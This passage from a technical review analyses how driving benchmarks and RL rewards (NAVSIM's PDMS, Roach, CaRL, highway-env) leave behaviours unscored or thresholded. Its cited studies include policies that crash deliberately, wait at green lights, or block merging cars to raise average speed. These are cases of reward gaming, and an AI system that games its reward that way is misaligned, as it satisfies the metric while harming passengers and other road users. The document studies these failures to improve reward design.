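$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial D} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial c} \times h'(D)$$

The first factor is how much the total changes with the subscore, and the second is how much the subscore changes with the behaviour. If either is zero, the planner can change $D$ without affecting its score.

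In PDMS, comfort has 2 of the 12 points of weight, so when both gates are 1, the total changes by one sixth of any change in the comfort subscore. The limit for jerk along the direction of travel is 4.13 m/s³. If jerk rises from 1 to 4 m/s³, the subscore stays at 1 and the total doesn't change. At the limit, the subscore drops to 0 and the total falls by about 0.17.

If the score omits a behaviour, the first factor is zero everywhere, so the behaviour can get worse without limit. A thresholded behaviour can get worse only up to the threshold, because the second factor is zero only inside the passing region. A gate at 0 also makes the first factor zero for every term it multiplies.

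### Driving direction, which PDMS omits

NAVSIM's original scorer computes a subscore for driving direction but gives it a weight of zero. To test the effect, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of trajectories with the same speeds. In each pair, one trajectory followed the centre of the route, and the other ran 1.75 or 3.5 m to the side, in a lane marked on the map as oncoming. They kept 42 pairs in which both trajectories passed the gates, made nearly equal progress and had the same subscores for time to collision and comfort. The shifted trajectories travelled an average of 8.80 m against traffic, yet the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019. If direction had been a gate, as it is in EPDMS, the difference would have been 0.80.

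These trajectories show what the score permits, but no planner chose them. The table shows results for real planners on about 12,000 test scenes, with scores from 0 to 1. PDMS omits both direction and lane keeping. Heading jitter, in radians, sums the changes in how sharply the planned path turns from one half-second to the next, so it is zero for a straight line or a steady curve.

| Planner, before → after | PDMS | Direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
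|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

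The first version in each pair was trained by imitation, and the second was also trained with reinforcement learning, though the two versions of DiffusionDrive differ in other ways too. In the first four pairs, direction and lane keeping got worse as PDMS improved. Most of these losses are small, and Qwen-Drive's change on the direction measure is too small to distinguish from chance.

TOAD, a method that searches for higher-scoring trajectories while the car drives, shows the same pattern without any training. On 450 hard scenes, one round of search raised the PDMS of the candidate with the highest predicted score by 0.008, but lowered its direction subscore from 0.94 to 0.91 and its EPDMS from 0.809 to 0.795. When TOAD searched with a score that includes direction, the direction subscore of the final trajectories rose from 0.993 to 0.994. That search also used a different model and different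 weights, so the rise may not come from including direction, but the result is consistent with adding the missing behaviour to the score as a remedy.

### Comfort, which almost every trajectory passes

Comfort counts towards PDMS only as a pass or a fail. Of 291,504 evaluations, 410 (0.14%) failed the comfort check. On the hard scenes, both versions of DiffusionDrive and the human drivers stayed far from the limits, using on average only about a third of the allowed range even on the measure that came closest to its limit. One of the six comfort checks can't fail, because the simulated car's reported lateral acceleration is always zero. Li and colleagues had the same problem with FlowR2A, and trained the part that picks the final trajectory on EPDMS's history comfort instead.

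A subscore that is almost always 1 gives a planner almost no training signal. It adds the same 1/6 to nearly every trajectory that passes the gates, and GRPO cancels this constant when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

PDMS also gives the same score to trajectories that differ in smoothness, so the planner has no reason to prefer the smoother ones. DiffusionDrive v2 generates 800 candidate trajectories per scene. In 274 of the 450 hard scenes, more than one candidate had the highest PDMS, and in those scenes an average of about 147 candidates tied. The heading jitter of tied candidates ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians, and their peak lateral acceleration ranged from 1.0 to 6.3 m/s².

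Progress is a continuous measure, but it cannot break these ties when the trajectories are safe and get at least as far as the rule-based reference planner, because they all receive the full score of 1. EPDMS hardly helps, as it still had ties in 269 scenes, probably because most of its extra terms are also thresholds.

Because smoother and rougher driving can score the same within a threshold, a planner could drive more roughly without losing points. Plan-R1, which Tang and colleagues trained for nuPlan, provides some evidence that this happens. Its training reward did not penalize jerk below the comfort threshold. After reinforcement learning, its average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ in recorded traffic, and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ when other cars reacted.

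One would expect a flat region to have this effect, but the increase is mild. The new averages are at most a quarter of NAVSIM's limit, and most passengers would probably not notice the difference. Progress, staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit all improved. The threshold arguably worked as intended, by letting the planner give up smoothness that hardly matters for improvements that do matter. The averages may hide some rougher drives, though, since the share of scenarios that failed the comfort test in reactive traffic rose from 0.4% to 1.3%. At-fault collisions showed no clear change in either kind of traffic, although they had become rarer in Tang and colleagues' own tests.

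### Why a continuous comfort score made little difference

If the flat region hides rough driving, the natural fix is to replace the pass mark with a continuous score. Zhu and colleagues tried three versions on trajectories that DiffusionDrive had already produced. The strictest was

$$c = 1 - \max_k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the share of limit $k$ that the trajectory uses, and $c$ cannot go below 0. A trajectory that uses a third of its tightest limit gets 0.67 instead of 1. These are the average scores on the 450 hard scenes:

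| Comfort subscore | DiffusionDrive v1 | DiffusionDrive v2 | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0.704 | 0.733 | 0.899 |
| Continuous, strictest version | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.846 |

v2's lead over v1 shrank from 0.028 to 0.018. The other two versions preserved 83% and 97% of the lead. It is surprising at first that v2 stayed ahead, since its plans wobble about three times as much as v1's.

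This happens because NAVSIM's subscores measure how a simplified car moves when a simulated controller steers it along the plan, not the plan itself. The controller can't follow rapid wobbles in the plan, so it smooths them out before the comfort subscore is computed, and even a more sensitive subscore couldn't detect them.

To check this, Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans by replacing each planned position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removed 70% of the heading jitter of v2 on the hard scenes and changed PDMS by −0.003, which is within the margin of error. They also evened out the short bursts of speed in Qwen-Drive's plans while keeping the path the same. This cut the largest change in speed from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s² and changed PDMS by −0.0002.

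The same smoothing helps explain how ReCogDrive-2B could gain 0.042 in PDMS while its heading jitter more than tripled. A jitter of 1.69 radians means that the turn in each half-second differs from the turn in the previous one by about 16° on average, compared with 5° before reinforcement learning. Peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the simulated car it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. (Some jitter may be harmless, since the direction between two planned positions is unreliable when the car is barely moving.)

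Changing what the comfort subscore measures had a larger effect than changing its shape. EPDMS's history comfort is still pass or fail, but it adds the car's recorded past motion to the start of the trajectory, so it detects a sudden change where the plan begins. On the full test set, DiffusionDrive v2 scores 0.891 on it and v1 scores 0.984. Rescoring the hard scenes with EPDMS eliminated v2's lead, although the direction and lane-keeping terms also contributed.

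### NoRD as a counterexample

NoRD also trained on PDMS, yet it improved on every measure in the table. On the full test set, its history comfort rose too, from 0.957 to 0.977. Flat regions and omitted terms therefore don't necessarily make a planner worse. They give it no incentive either way, so its behaviour depends on other influences.

One such influence may be how badly NoRD drove to begin with. Its imitation-trained version had a PDMS of 0.738 and failed a gate in 18% of scenes. Learning to stay on the road probably also improves direction and lane keeping. Even after further training, NoRD had a jitter of 0.78, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 for the imitation-trained versions of the other planners in the table.

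The form of NoRD's plans may also have an influence. NoRD assembles each plan from a fixed set of 2,048 half-second pieces, which Rawal and colleagues obtained by grouping recorded trajectories. Reinforcement learning can change which pieces NoRD chooses, but it can't add a new wobble within a piece. ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive don't have this restriction. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same planner with and without the fixed set.

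NoRD also shows how a gate can distort the meaning of another subscore. Its reported progress rose by 0.091. Since NAVSIM records zero progress when a trajectory fails a gate,

$$\text{reported progress} = \text{share of scenes passing the gates} \times \text{average progress in those scenes}$$

The share of scenes that passed rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while average progress in those scenes went from 0.846 to 0.847. NoRD's plans became slightly slower and shorter. Its gain in progress came from failing less often, not from driving further.

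### When the car replans

A planner that requests jerky motion may cause problems on the road even if the controller smooths it out. Real cars have controllers too, and Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and controller working well together is not a fault in the benchmark. But NAVSIM scores a single plan, whereas a car on the road makes a new plan several times per second, each starting from wherever the last one took it.

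They therefore tested the planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. Each test lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half-second, on 288 scenes chosen because another planner had failed in similar situations. In one condition, the controller from NAVSIM followed the plans. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly to where the plan said it would be. Everything else was the same, including the first plan. The table shows how much optimisation changed PDMS in each condition:

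| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Reinforcement learning improved three planners with the controller but made them worse with playback. For example, it reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but increased that number from 26 to 111 with playback.

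A planner that repeatedly replans can keep postponing a slowdown. In an earlier set of playback tests, 83% of Qwen-Drive's plans after reinforcement learning included slowing down after the first half-second. But by then the planner had made a new plan, with a speed for that moment that was on average 2.2 m/s higher than in the previous plan. At one junction, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. With the controller, the average upward revision was only 0.6 m/s.

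The tests show that a gain in PDMS can depend on the controller used to compute it, but they don't establish that training exploited the controller by learning to request motion that would be smoothed away before scoring. When Qwen-Drive had to follow its first plan for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by only −0.005. The harm therefore depended on feedback from one plan to the next, and Zhu and colleagues did not isolate which part of the requested motion caused it. The tests were also short and deliberately difficult, and the other cars did not react.

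### Why high-scoring trajectories lie near the edge

Although the thresholded term is constant inside the passing region, another term often improves as the planner approaches the threshold. Suppose a car ahead is driving at a steady 10 m/s, and two plans both end at that speed, one 20 m behind the car and the other 3 m behind. Both pass the time-to-collision test if they slow down early enough, because neither is closing in on the car at the end. If the maximum safe progress for the scene is 50 m and neither plan exceeds it, the second plan scores 0.14 higher for travelling 17 m further, even though it leaves almost no time to respond if the car ahead brakes.

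If one term keeps improving up to a limit and no other term gets worse before it, the best choice is at the limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for policies that must keep an expected cost, such as the rate of near misses, from exceeding a set limit. If the limit matters, some policy that exceeds it has a higher return than the best permitted one. If the best permitted policy stayed strictly below the limit, mixing in a little of the riskier policy would raise the return without exceeding the limit, so the original policy could not have been the best.

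PDMS weakens this incentive in one respect, because a trajectory that gets as far as the reference planner scores no higher for going closer to the edge. This is partly why so many candidates tie for the top score.

Li and colleagues found that high-reward trajectories often lie close to the boundary of what the hard constraints allow, which caused problems for FlowR2A. The model learns to generate trajectories that match a requested set of scores, so after training, users can request a high score. But two almost identical trajectories can fall on opposite sides of the boundary, and a model that generates smoothly varying trajectories tends to blur it. As a result, some of the trajectories FlowR2A generates near the boundary violate the constraints.

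The first remedy was to train on values for every time step instead of one pass or fail for the whole trajectory. With a single trajectory per scene, this raised the time-to-collision subscore from 88.8 to 94.9 out of 100 and PDMS from 86.7 to 89.4, with almost no loss of progress.

They also added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, to the progress and total scores during training. Without it, an exact score can act as a label for one trajectory, and the model learns to recall that trajectory instead of learning what makes a trajectory good. With noise, each requested score corresponds to a range of good trajectories, and PDMS rose from 84.8 to 89.4.

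These changes did not remove the edge. The finished model gave these results, out of 100, for different requested scores:

| Requested score | Actual PDMS | Progress | Time to collision | No at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 96.4 | 98.9 |
| 0.95 | 90.3 | 85.1 | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| 1.00 | 89.6 | 88.4 | 92.6 | 98.0 |

Requesting a perfect score produced a worse score than requesting 0.95. The 0.95 target works like the margin below a speed limit, except that someone has to choose it by hand.

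In normal use, FlowR2A generates 60 trajectories and a separate network selects one. Li and colleagues trained this network with a time-to-collision value that rises steadily from 0 at impact to 1 at two seconds, in place of a pass-or-fail threshold. A trajectory that only just passes the threshold therefore scores lower than one with plenty of room. Tripling this term's weight in the selection raised the time-to-collision subscore from 96.0 to 97.1 and lowered progress from 90.1 to 88.0. The added caution lowered the overall score, PDMS, by only 0.2.

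A designer can also make a threshold impossible to cross. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) argues that a comfort penalty only discourages harsh driving, because the best policy will still drive harshly whenever it gains more reward than the penalty takes away. The paper instead limits the policy to actions that keep the car's motion within the comfort limits. These limits are adjustable in case the car needs a harsh manoeuvre in an emergency, and according to the paper, the most permissive setting covers the extremes of human driving. The policy may still drive right up to the limits if the reward favours doing so. The reward therefore has to determine the driving style within them, as the paper acknowledges.

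### A stop line as a threshold

Thresholds can also fail because they are in the wrong place. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, a policy controls only the car's speed, changing it by up to 3 m/s once per second. The first version of the reward penalised the car if it failed to brake or stop within a fixed distance of a red light or an occupied pedestrian crossing. The car stopped too early when this distance was long, and when it was shorter, the car learned to break the rule while avoiding the penalty.

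No single length works well for the penalty zone. A car travelling at 12 m/s that brakes as hard as it can covers another 9, 6 and 3 m in successive seconds, or 18 m in total. If the zone is 40 m long and a stop anywhere inside it counts, the car can stop 35 m from the line and has no incentive to move closer. If the zone is 10 m long, it starts too late for the car to stop before the line. The car can even skip the zone by being 11 m before the line at one decision and 1 m past it at the next. The paper doesn't describe how its policy evaded the penalty, but this would be an easy way.

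The solution was to treat the stop line as another car. Whenever the light turns yellow or red, or a pedestrian is crossing, the simulator places a stationary virtual vehicle of zero length at the line. The terms that already taught the policy to follow other cars then also teach it to stop. In the fast driving mode, they are

$$r = 2 f_{\text{TTC}} + 3 f_{\text{headway}}, \qquad f_{\text{TTC}} = \begin{cases} \ln(t/2), & t \le 2 \\ 0, & t > 2 \end{cases}$$

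where $t$ is the time to collision in seconds. The headway term is a bell-like curve fitted to the gaps that human drivers leave, with its peak at about 1.3 seconds.

For a stationary vehicle of zero length, time to collision and headway both equal the distance to the line divided by the car's speed. The sum of the two terms peaks at about 1.6 seconds, which is 16 m from the line at 10 m/s and 8 m at 5 m/s, so the car has to slow down as it approaches to keep collecting the reward. The target distance therefore adjusts to speed instead of being fixed, and the penalty for getting too close grows smoothly from zero. Because the car can brake at no more than 3 m/s², it has to start braking earlier than these values suggest, and a policy trained on the return can learn to do so.

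The virtual vehicle doesn't remove every jump in the reward. If the light turns yellow when the car is 5 m from the line at 12 m/s, the virtual vehicle appears 0.4 seconds ahead, and the time-to-collision term immediately drops to about −3.1. The car can't stop in time, so the penalty can only train the planner to approach green lights more slowly, which may not be what the designer wants.

The fast and comfortable driving policies each completed 25 simulated test drives without a collision. That is encouraging, but the paper includes no count of how often the cars ran a red light and no comparison of the virtual vehicle with the earlier thresholds in the same tests. The main support for the replacement is the developers' account of what went wrong, and the geometry of braking makes that account easy to believe.

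## How rewards added up over time can favour waiting or crashing

A reward function can score individual steps sensibly but whole drives badly. Training raises the return, which depends on the number of steps as well as the reward for each one. The policy can therefore gain by ending the episode early if most steps have negative rewards, or by prolonging it if most have positive rewards, even if that means standing still.

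### When crashing costs less than driving

Suppose a car loses 0.1 points for each step it is off the lane centre and 10 points for a crash, which ends the episode. In a single step, the crash penalty is a hundred times the offset penalty. But if the car stays off centre for a full episode of 500 steps, the offset penalties add up to 50, so crashing at once scores 40 points better than driving to the end.

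Discounting changes the comparison. With a penalty of $c$ in every step, $n$ steps cost

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

For $c = 0.1$ and $n = 500$, this gives:

| Discount factor | Cost of driving for 500 steps | Cost of crashing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.995 | 18.4 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.93 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 10 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, driving on instead scores higher than crashing, but only by 0.07. A change of 0.005 in the discount factor can decide whether the car crashes on purpose, which few designers would expect.

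The discounted step penalties can't add up to more than $c/(1-\gamma)$, however long the drive. At a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is $100c$, so the break-even penalty in this example is 0.1 per step. Above that, crashing immediately gives the lowest total penalty. With a step penalty of 0.12, for instance, the total is 12 for driving forever, 11.3 for crashing after 100 steps and 10 for crashing at once.

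*Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a simulated model car on the track of a Portuguese robotics championship. The researchers trained the car with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The car learned to crash as quickly as possible under their first reward, which subtracted a penalty proportional to its distance from the lane centre. Leaving the track, or entering its sections in the wrong order, incurred a penalty of 10 and ended the episode.

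The reported training runs used a discount factor of 0.99. If the first attempt did too, crashing would have lost less reward than driving on with an average offset penalty of more than 0.1 per step. A car that stopped at the lane centre would have lost nothing, so crashing was never the best policy. But under an untrained policy the car weaves and collects large penalties, and the policy can learn to leave the track much sooner than it can learn to steer.

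Fernandes and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a reward for speed, which also gave the car a reason not to park in the middle of the lane. On a simplified track, the trained car completed five test episodes of 2,048 steps each without crashing. Training failed on the full track, which had pedestrian crossings and parking spaces, and they attribute this to the extra lines in the camera image. They do not report a comparison of the two rewards in otherwise identical runs, so the evidence that the speed reward made the difference is anecdotal, though the arithmetic makes it plausible.

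A speed reward works here if it makes the net reward for staying on the track positive in ordinary driving, even after the offset penalty. A larger crash penalty would work too, but it has to exceed the total of all the penalties the car might otherwise receive, which grows with the length of the episode. highway-env avoids the problem by keeping its rescaled rewards at zero or above.

Rewarding speed can also produce bad driving. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) describes several rewards tried in highway-env. With a large reward for speed, the car accelerated constantly and soon crashed. With a reward for every second at any positive speed, it avoided collisions but drove too cautiously.

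An invented example shows why the first attempt failed. Suppose a reckless car collects the speed reward for 5 seconds and then crashes, with a penalty of 1, while a cautious car collects it in only 4 of its 40 seconds. If the speed reward is 0.5 per second, the cautious car totals 2 and the reckless car 1.5. If it is 5 per second, the cautious car totals 20 and the reckless car 24.

Srinivasan and colleagues settled on a reward of 0.5 for accelerating or driving at top speed, and zero for slowing down or driving slowly. The car then survived longer, but it kept switching lanes when the neighbouring ones were empty. All the empty lanes earned the same reward and changing lanes carried no penalty, so staying in one lane earned no more than switching. Adding 0.3 per step for driving in the rightmost lane stopped the switching. Each correction fixed one problem and exposed another, which fits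 Knox and colleagues' finding that flaws in published driving rewards are nearly universal.

### When waiting earns more than arriving

With positive rewards, the car may learn never to finish. *Design of Reward Function on Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving* (Goto, Kizumi and Iwasaki, 2025) gives the example of a car one step before the goal, which can either stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or finish and earn 1.0 once. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, so the policy learns to wait just short of the goal.

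Their solution is to divide the last reward by $1-\gamma$. Finishing is then worth 100, the same as earning 1.0 per step forever, so the car gains by finishing as soon as possible, provided that waiting earns less than 1.0 per step. If waiting earned the full 1.0, the two would tie. The formula also multiplies the last reward however the episode ends, so a crash has to score zero. If a crash scored 0.8 because the car was otherwise driving well, it would be worth 80.

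A more complicated case comes from Roach, a policy trained in CARLA to act as a teacher for camera-based driving systems. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, gave it this reward:

| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 minus the difference between actual and desired speed, divided by 6 m/s |
| Position | −0.5 for each metre from the centre line of the route |
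| Heading | −1 for each radian (57°) from the direction of the route |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changes by more than 0.01 since the last step |
| Collision, red light or stop sign violation | −1 minus the speed in m/s, and the episode ends |
| More than 3.5 m off the route, or stationary for over 90 seconds | −1, and the episode ends |

The desired speed is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls linearly to zero as the car approaches an obstacle. A rule-based detector identifies obstacles, including red lights. A car waiting at a red light is therefore at the desired speed, and if it is also well positioned, it earns the full reward of 1 at every step.

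In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach on a newer and harder version of the CARLA benchmark and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. A car that stays stopped at a green light misses the speed reward for a short while, then collects it again throughout the next red phase, with no risk of a collision.

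But a car that drives perfectly also earns 1 per step, so it is not obvious why waiting should be attractive. To see why, consider a light that is red for 30 seconds at a time and a policy that acts ten times a second, with Roach's discount factor of 0.99. A clumsy driver who does 5 m/s, stays 20 cm off centre and keeps adjusting the steering earns about 0.63 per step. Counting from the moment the light turns green, the returns are:

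| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Drive perfectly | 100 |
| Keep waiting, if green lasts 3 seconds | 73 |
| Drive clumsily, without crashing | 63 |
| Keep waiting, if green lasts 10 seconds | 35 |

Waiting never gives a higher return than perfect driving, but it can easily give a higher return than a half-trained policy gets by driving. If that policy also has a 1% chance of crashing in each step, its return falls below 30, and waiting is better even when the green phase lasts 10 seconds.

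The rule that ends the episode after 90 seconds at a standstill does little to prevent this. Ninety seconds is 900 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 900 steps away keeps about 0.01% of its value. When the light turns green, the eventual end of the episode therefore gives the policy almost no incentive to move.

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the waiting with a policy that had trained on about 2 million steps. In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped waiting, as one would expect if it learns to drive well enough to earn more reward by driving. The final policy still slowed down near green lights. In one example, it slowed from 4 to 3 m/s on the approach and accelerated to 5 m/s after passing the light. Jaeger and colleagues suspect it slowed down to catch the next red phase. It could also have been ordinary caution, since the light might change and the penalty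 for running a red light is larger at higher speed.

Zhang and colleagues had already described other problems with the speed term. On highways, Roach slowed down for cars in neighbouring lanes because the detector had treated them as obstacles during training. Roach also tended to collide after right turns, because the detector covered only a sector of about 40° and missed cars and pedestrians on the right. Zhang and colleagues suggested either improving the detector or replacing the speed term with one that did not depend on the detector.

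### Rewarding only route completion

Jaeger and colleagues took the second course. Their planner, CaRL, earns reward only for completing its route:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step $t$, so a whole route earns at most 100 points. The soft penalties $p_t$ are factors between 0 and 1 that multiply this progress. The terminal penalty $T$ is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise. Six events end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, and standing still for 90 seconds.

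These are the soft penalties in CARLA:

| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Distance from the lane centre, except at intersections | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Predicted collision within 1 second | 0.5 |
| Harsh driving | Falls from 1 to 0.5 with the number of comfort limits broken, out of six |

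Jaeger and colleagues followed three principles:

1. The total reward available is finite, so the car can't collect rewards indefinitely by waiting.
2. The reward specifies what the car should achieve but not how, and doesn't depend on a rule-based planner.
3. The policy with the highest return should also have the highest score on the benchmark.

Under this reward, waiting at a green light earns nothing. Crashing to escape penalties doesn't help either, because the soft penalties can reduce a step's reward to zero but never below it.

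The terminal penalty $T$ is deliberately small. An untrained policy that crashes after 50 m of a 1 km route gets 5 − 1 = 4 points, more than the zero it would get for staying parked. If $T$ were 50, the same policy would get −45 and might learn never to set off. With the small penalty, a crash lowers the total reward mainly because the policy loses the points it could have earned on the rest of the route.

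Penalty factors that multiply the reward for progress have no effect on a step in which the car makes no progress, so a car could brake violently to a standstill and lose almost no reward. To prevent this, Jaeger and colleagues keep applying the factors for predicted collisions and harsh driving for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

This could reward waiting. At 5 m/s, a car covers 25% of a 1 km route in 50 seconds. With a factor of 0.5 it earns 12.5 points for that stretch, but if it parked until the penalty expired, it would earn the full 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, driving on is worth about 2.5 points and waiting first only 0.03. Jaeger and colleagues rely entirely on the discount factor to favour an earlier arrival, because nothing in the reward itself does.

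A finite total is also not enough on its own to discourage waiting, as their version for nuPlan shows. Simulations there always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that has finished can earn nothing more. The policy drove aggressively to make quick progress and paid less attention to collisions. Jaeger and colleagues added a survival bonus:

$$r_t^* = 0.4\,r_t + \frac{60}{N}$$

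where $N$ is the number of steps, 150. The total is still at most 100, but a car that stands still for 15 seconds now gets 60. The incentive to drive remains fairly strong, because an attempt that earns 100 if it succeeds and about 50 if it ends in a crash halfway is better than standing still unless it fails about 80% of the time.

### How the two rewards performed

Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with both rewards using PPO and tested them on 36 routes in CARLA, each 1 to 2 km long with several dangerous situations. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction. They also varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over for one update. These are the mean scores of five training runs, with their standard deviations:

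| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Roach's reward was clearly better at the smaller size. It gives feedback on speed, position and heading at every step, so the policy can quickly learn which actions help. CaRL's reward gives no feedback on which way to steer until the steering affects progress or triggers a penalty.

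At the larger batch size, the policy trained on Roach's reward got stuck on many routes without driving at all. Standing still protected its position and heading rewards but reduced its speed reward. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes some of the randomness that would otherwise help the policy escape such a local optimum.

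Part of the collapse may have a simpler explanation. The larger mini-batch came from collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates. If the total amount of driving stayed the same, the policy made only a quarter as many updates and may not have had time to learn to steer. CaRL's policies improved under the same conditions, so the choice of reward must matter too, but a longer run with Roach's reward would show whether the policy was stuck or just needed more updates. When each reward is used with its better mini-batch size, CaRL's lead is only 4 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

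Large mini-batches are useful in practice mainly because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues used this parallelism to train CaRL on 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on eight GPUs. The driving score rose to 64, from 31 with 10 million steps and a mini-batch of 1,024. The 31 is lower than the 38 in the table mainly because they had also changed the policy's inputs, giving it a wider but coarser view and showing it the planned route only at intersections. Those changes made it harder to learn from little data but let the policy see fast cars in time.

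The final score is 42 points higher than Roach's with its original training settings. Much of this lead must come from the extra data, the new inputs and better settings, because better settings alone raised Roach's score from 22 to 34. Jaeger and colleagues did not train a policy with Roach's reward on 300 million steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of scale. It does show that a simple reward can support training at that scale. A rule-based planner scored higher, at 73, but it had information about the test situations that a real car wouldn't have.

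On nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version that added rewards for time to collision, speed limits and comfort to the reward for progress, with the same weights as nuPlan's own score. With twice as much training data, it scored about 2.5 points higher than the standard version, which used the simpler reward. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the policy trained with the expanded reward learned not to drive. The terms other than progress make up 11/16 of the total weight, and a parked car gets full marks on all of them. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so it can't stay parked.

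### The case for judging every step

Goto and colleagues argue that rewarding only the outcome is not enough for driving. In a game such as Pong, any way of winning a point is acceptable, so a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing may be enough. A car must also keep its distance, obey speed limits and give its passengers a comfortable ride. The researchers call a reward for the result alone *purpose-oriented* and one that constantly evaluates states and actions *process-oriented*.

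They point to a racing reward that gave the car its speed along the track in every step but penalised a collision with a wall only when it happened. A policy can easily learn to accelerate from such a reward, but learning to avoid walls takes longer and can be unstable. Their own design scores every aspect of driving from 0 to 1 in each step and multiplies the scores. Several of the scoring curves are piecewise. One, for example, is flat at 1 up to a threshold $\tau$ and falls along a bell curve beyond it:

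$$e(f) = \begin{cases} 1, & f < \tau \\ e^{-(f-\tau)^2/\alpha}, & f \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the measured quantity and $\alpha$ sets the tolerance. In simulation, the car learned to take the inside of corners and to slow down sharply before tight bends. On a highway, it learned to change lanes while adjusting its speed to the cars in front and behind.

CaRL's reward also evaluates the process, since it reduces the reward at every step for speeding, harsh driving and poor lane position. The main difference is that Jaeger and colleagues multiply progress, so a stationary car earns nothing however well it is positioned. Goto and colleagues multiply scores that a car can earn without making progress, so they have to enlarge the final reward to make the car finish. CaRL's design seems less likely to encourage waiting, but it makes early learning harder. Jaeger and colleagues also warn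 that algorithms based on Q-functions may struggle with it more than PPO does.

### What happens as policies become more capable

The crashing model car in the early example and Roach, which waited at green lights, both picked up unwanted behaviour that was easy to learn but did not earn the highest possible return. More training can help in such cases. But when the unwanted behaviour does earn the highest return, a more capable policy is more likely to find it.

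Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) demonstrated this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using a simulated highway where cars join from a slip road. The policy controlled some of the joining cars, and the others followed a model of human driving. The goal was short journeys with little acceleration, but the reward used the average speed of all the cars instead of journey time.

Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which raised the average speed. Suppose one of 20 cars is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone drives at 18 m/s, the average speed is 18 m/s. If it stays put and the other 19 drive at 20 m/s, the average is 19 m/s, although one car never arrives. In the experiment, the reward improved while average journey times became much longer.

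Once the networks reached a certain size, the policy switched abruptly from merging to blocking, and the true objective fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. A designer who tested only small networks would have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely a policy could control its cars' acceleration in the traffic simulator. Finer control left the reward roughly constant but made the true outcome worse.

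This was one of nine flawed rewards that they tested in four settings, which also included epidemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. In five cases, more capable policies did worse on the true objective, and four of those cases had a phase transition. The other four flaws did no such harm. For example, larger networks didn't do worse when the reward penalised acceleration too lightly in traffic. Greater capability is therefore a risk mainly when the reward and the true objective favour different policies, and a designer can't tell whether they do just from knowing that the reward is flawed.

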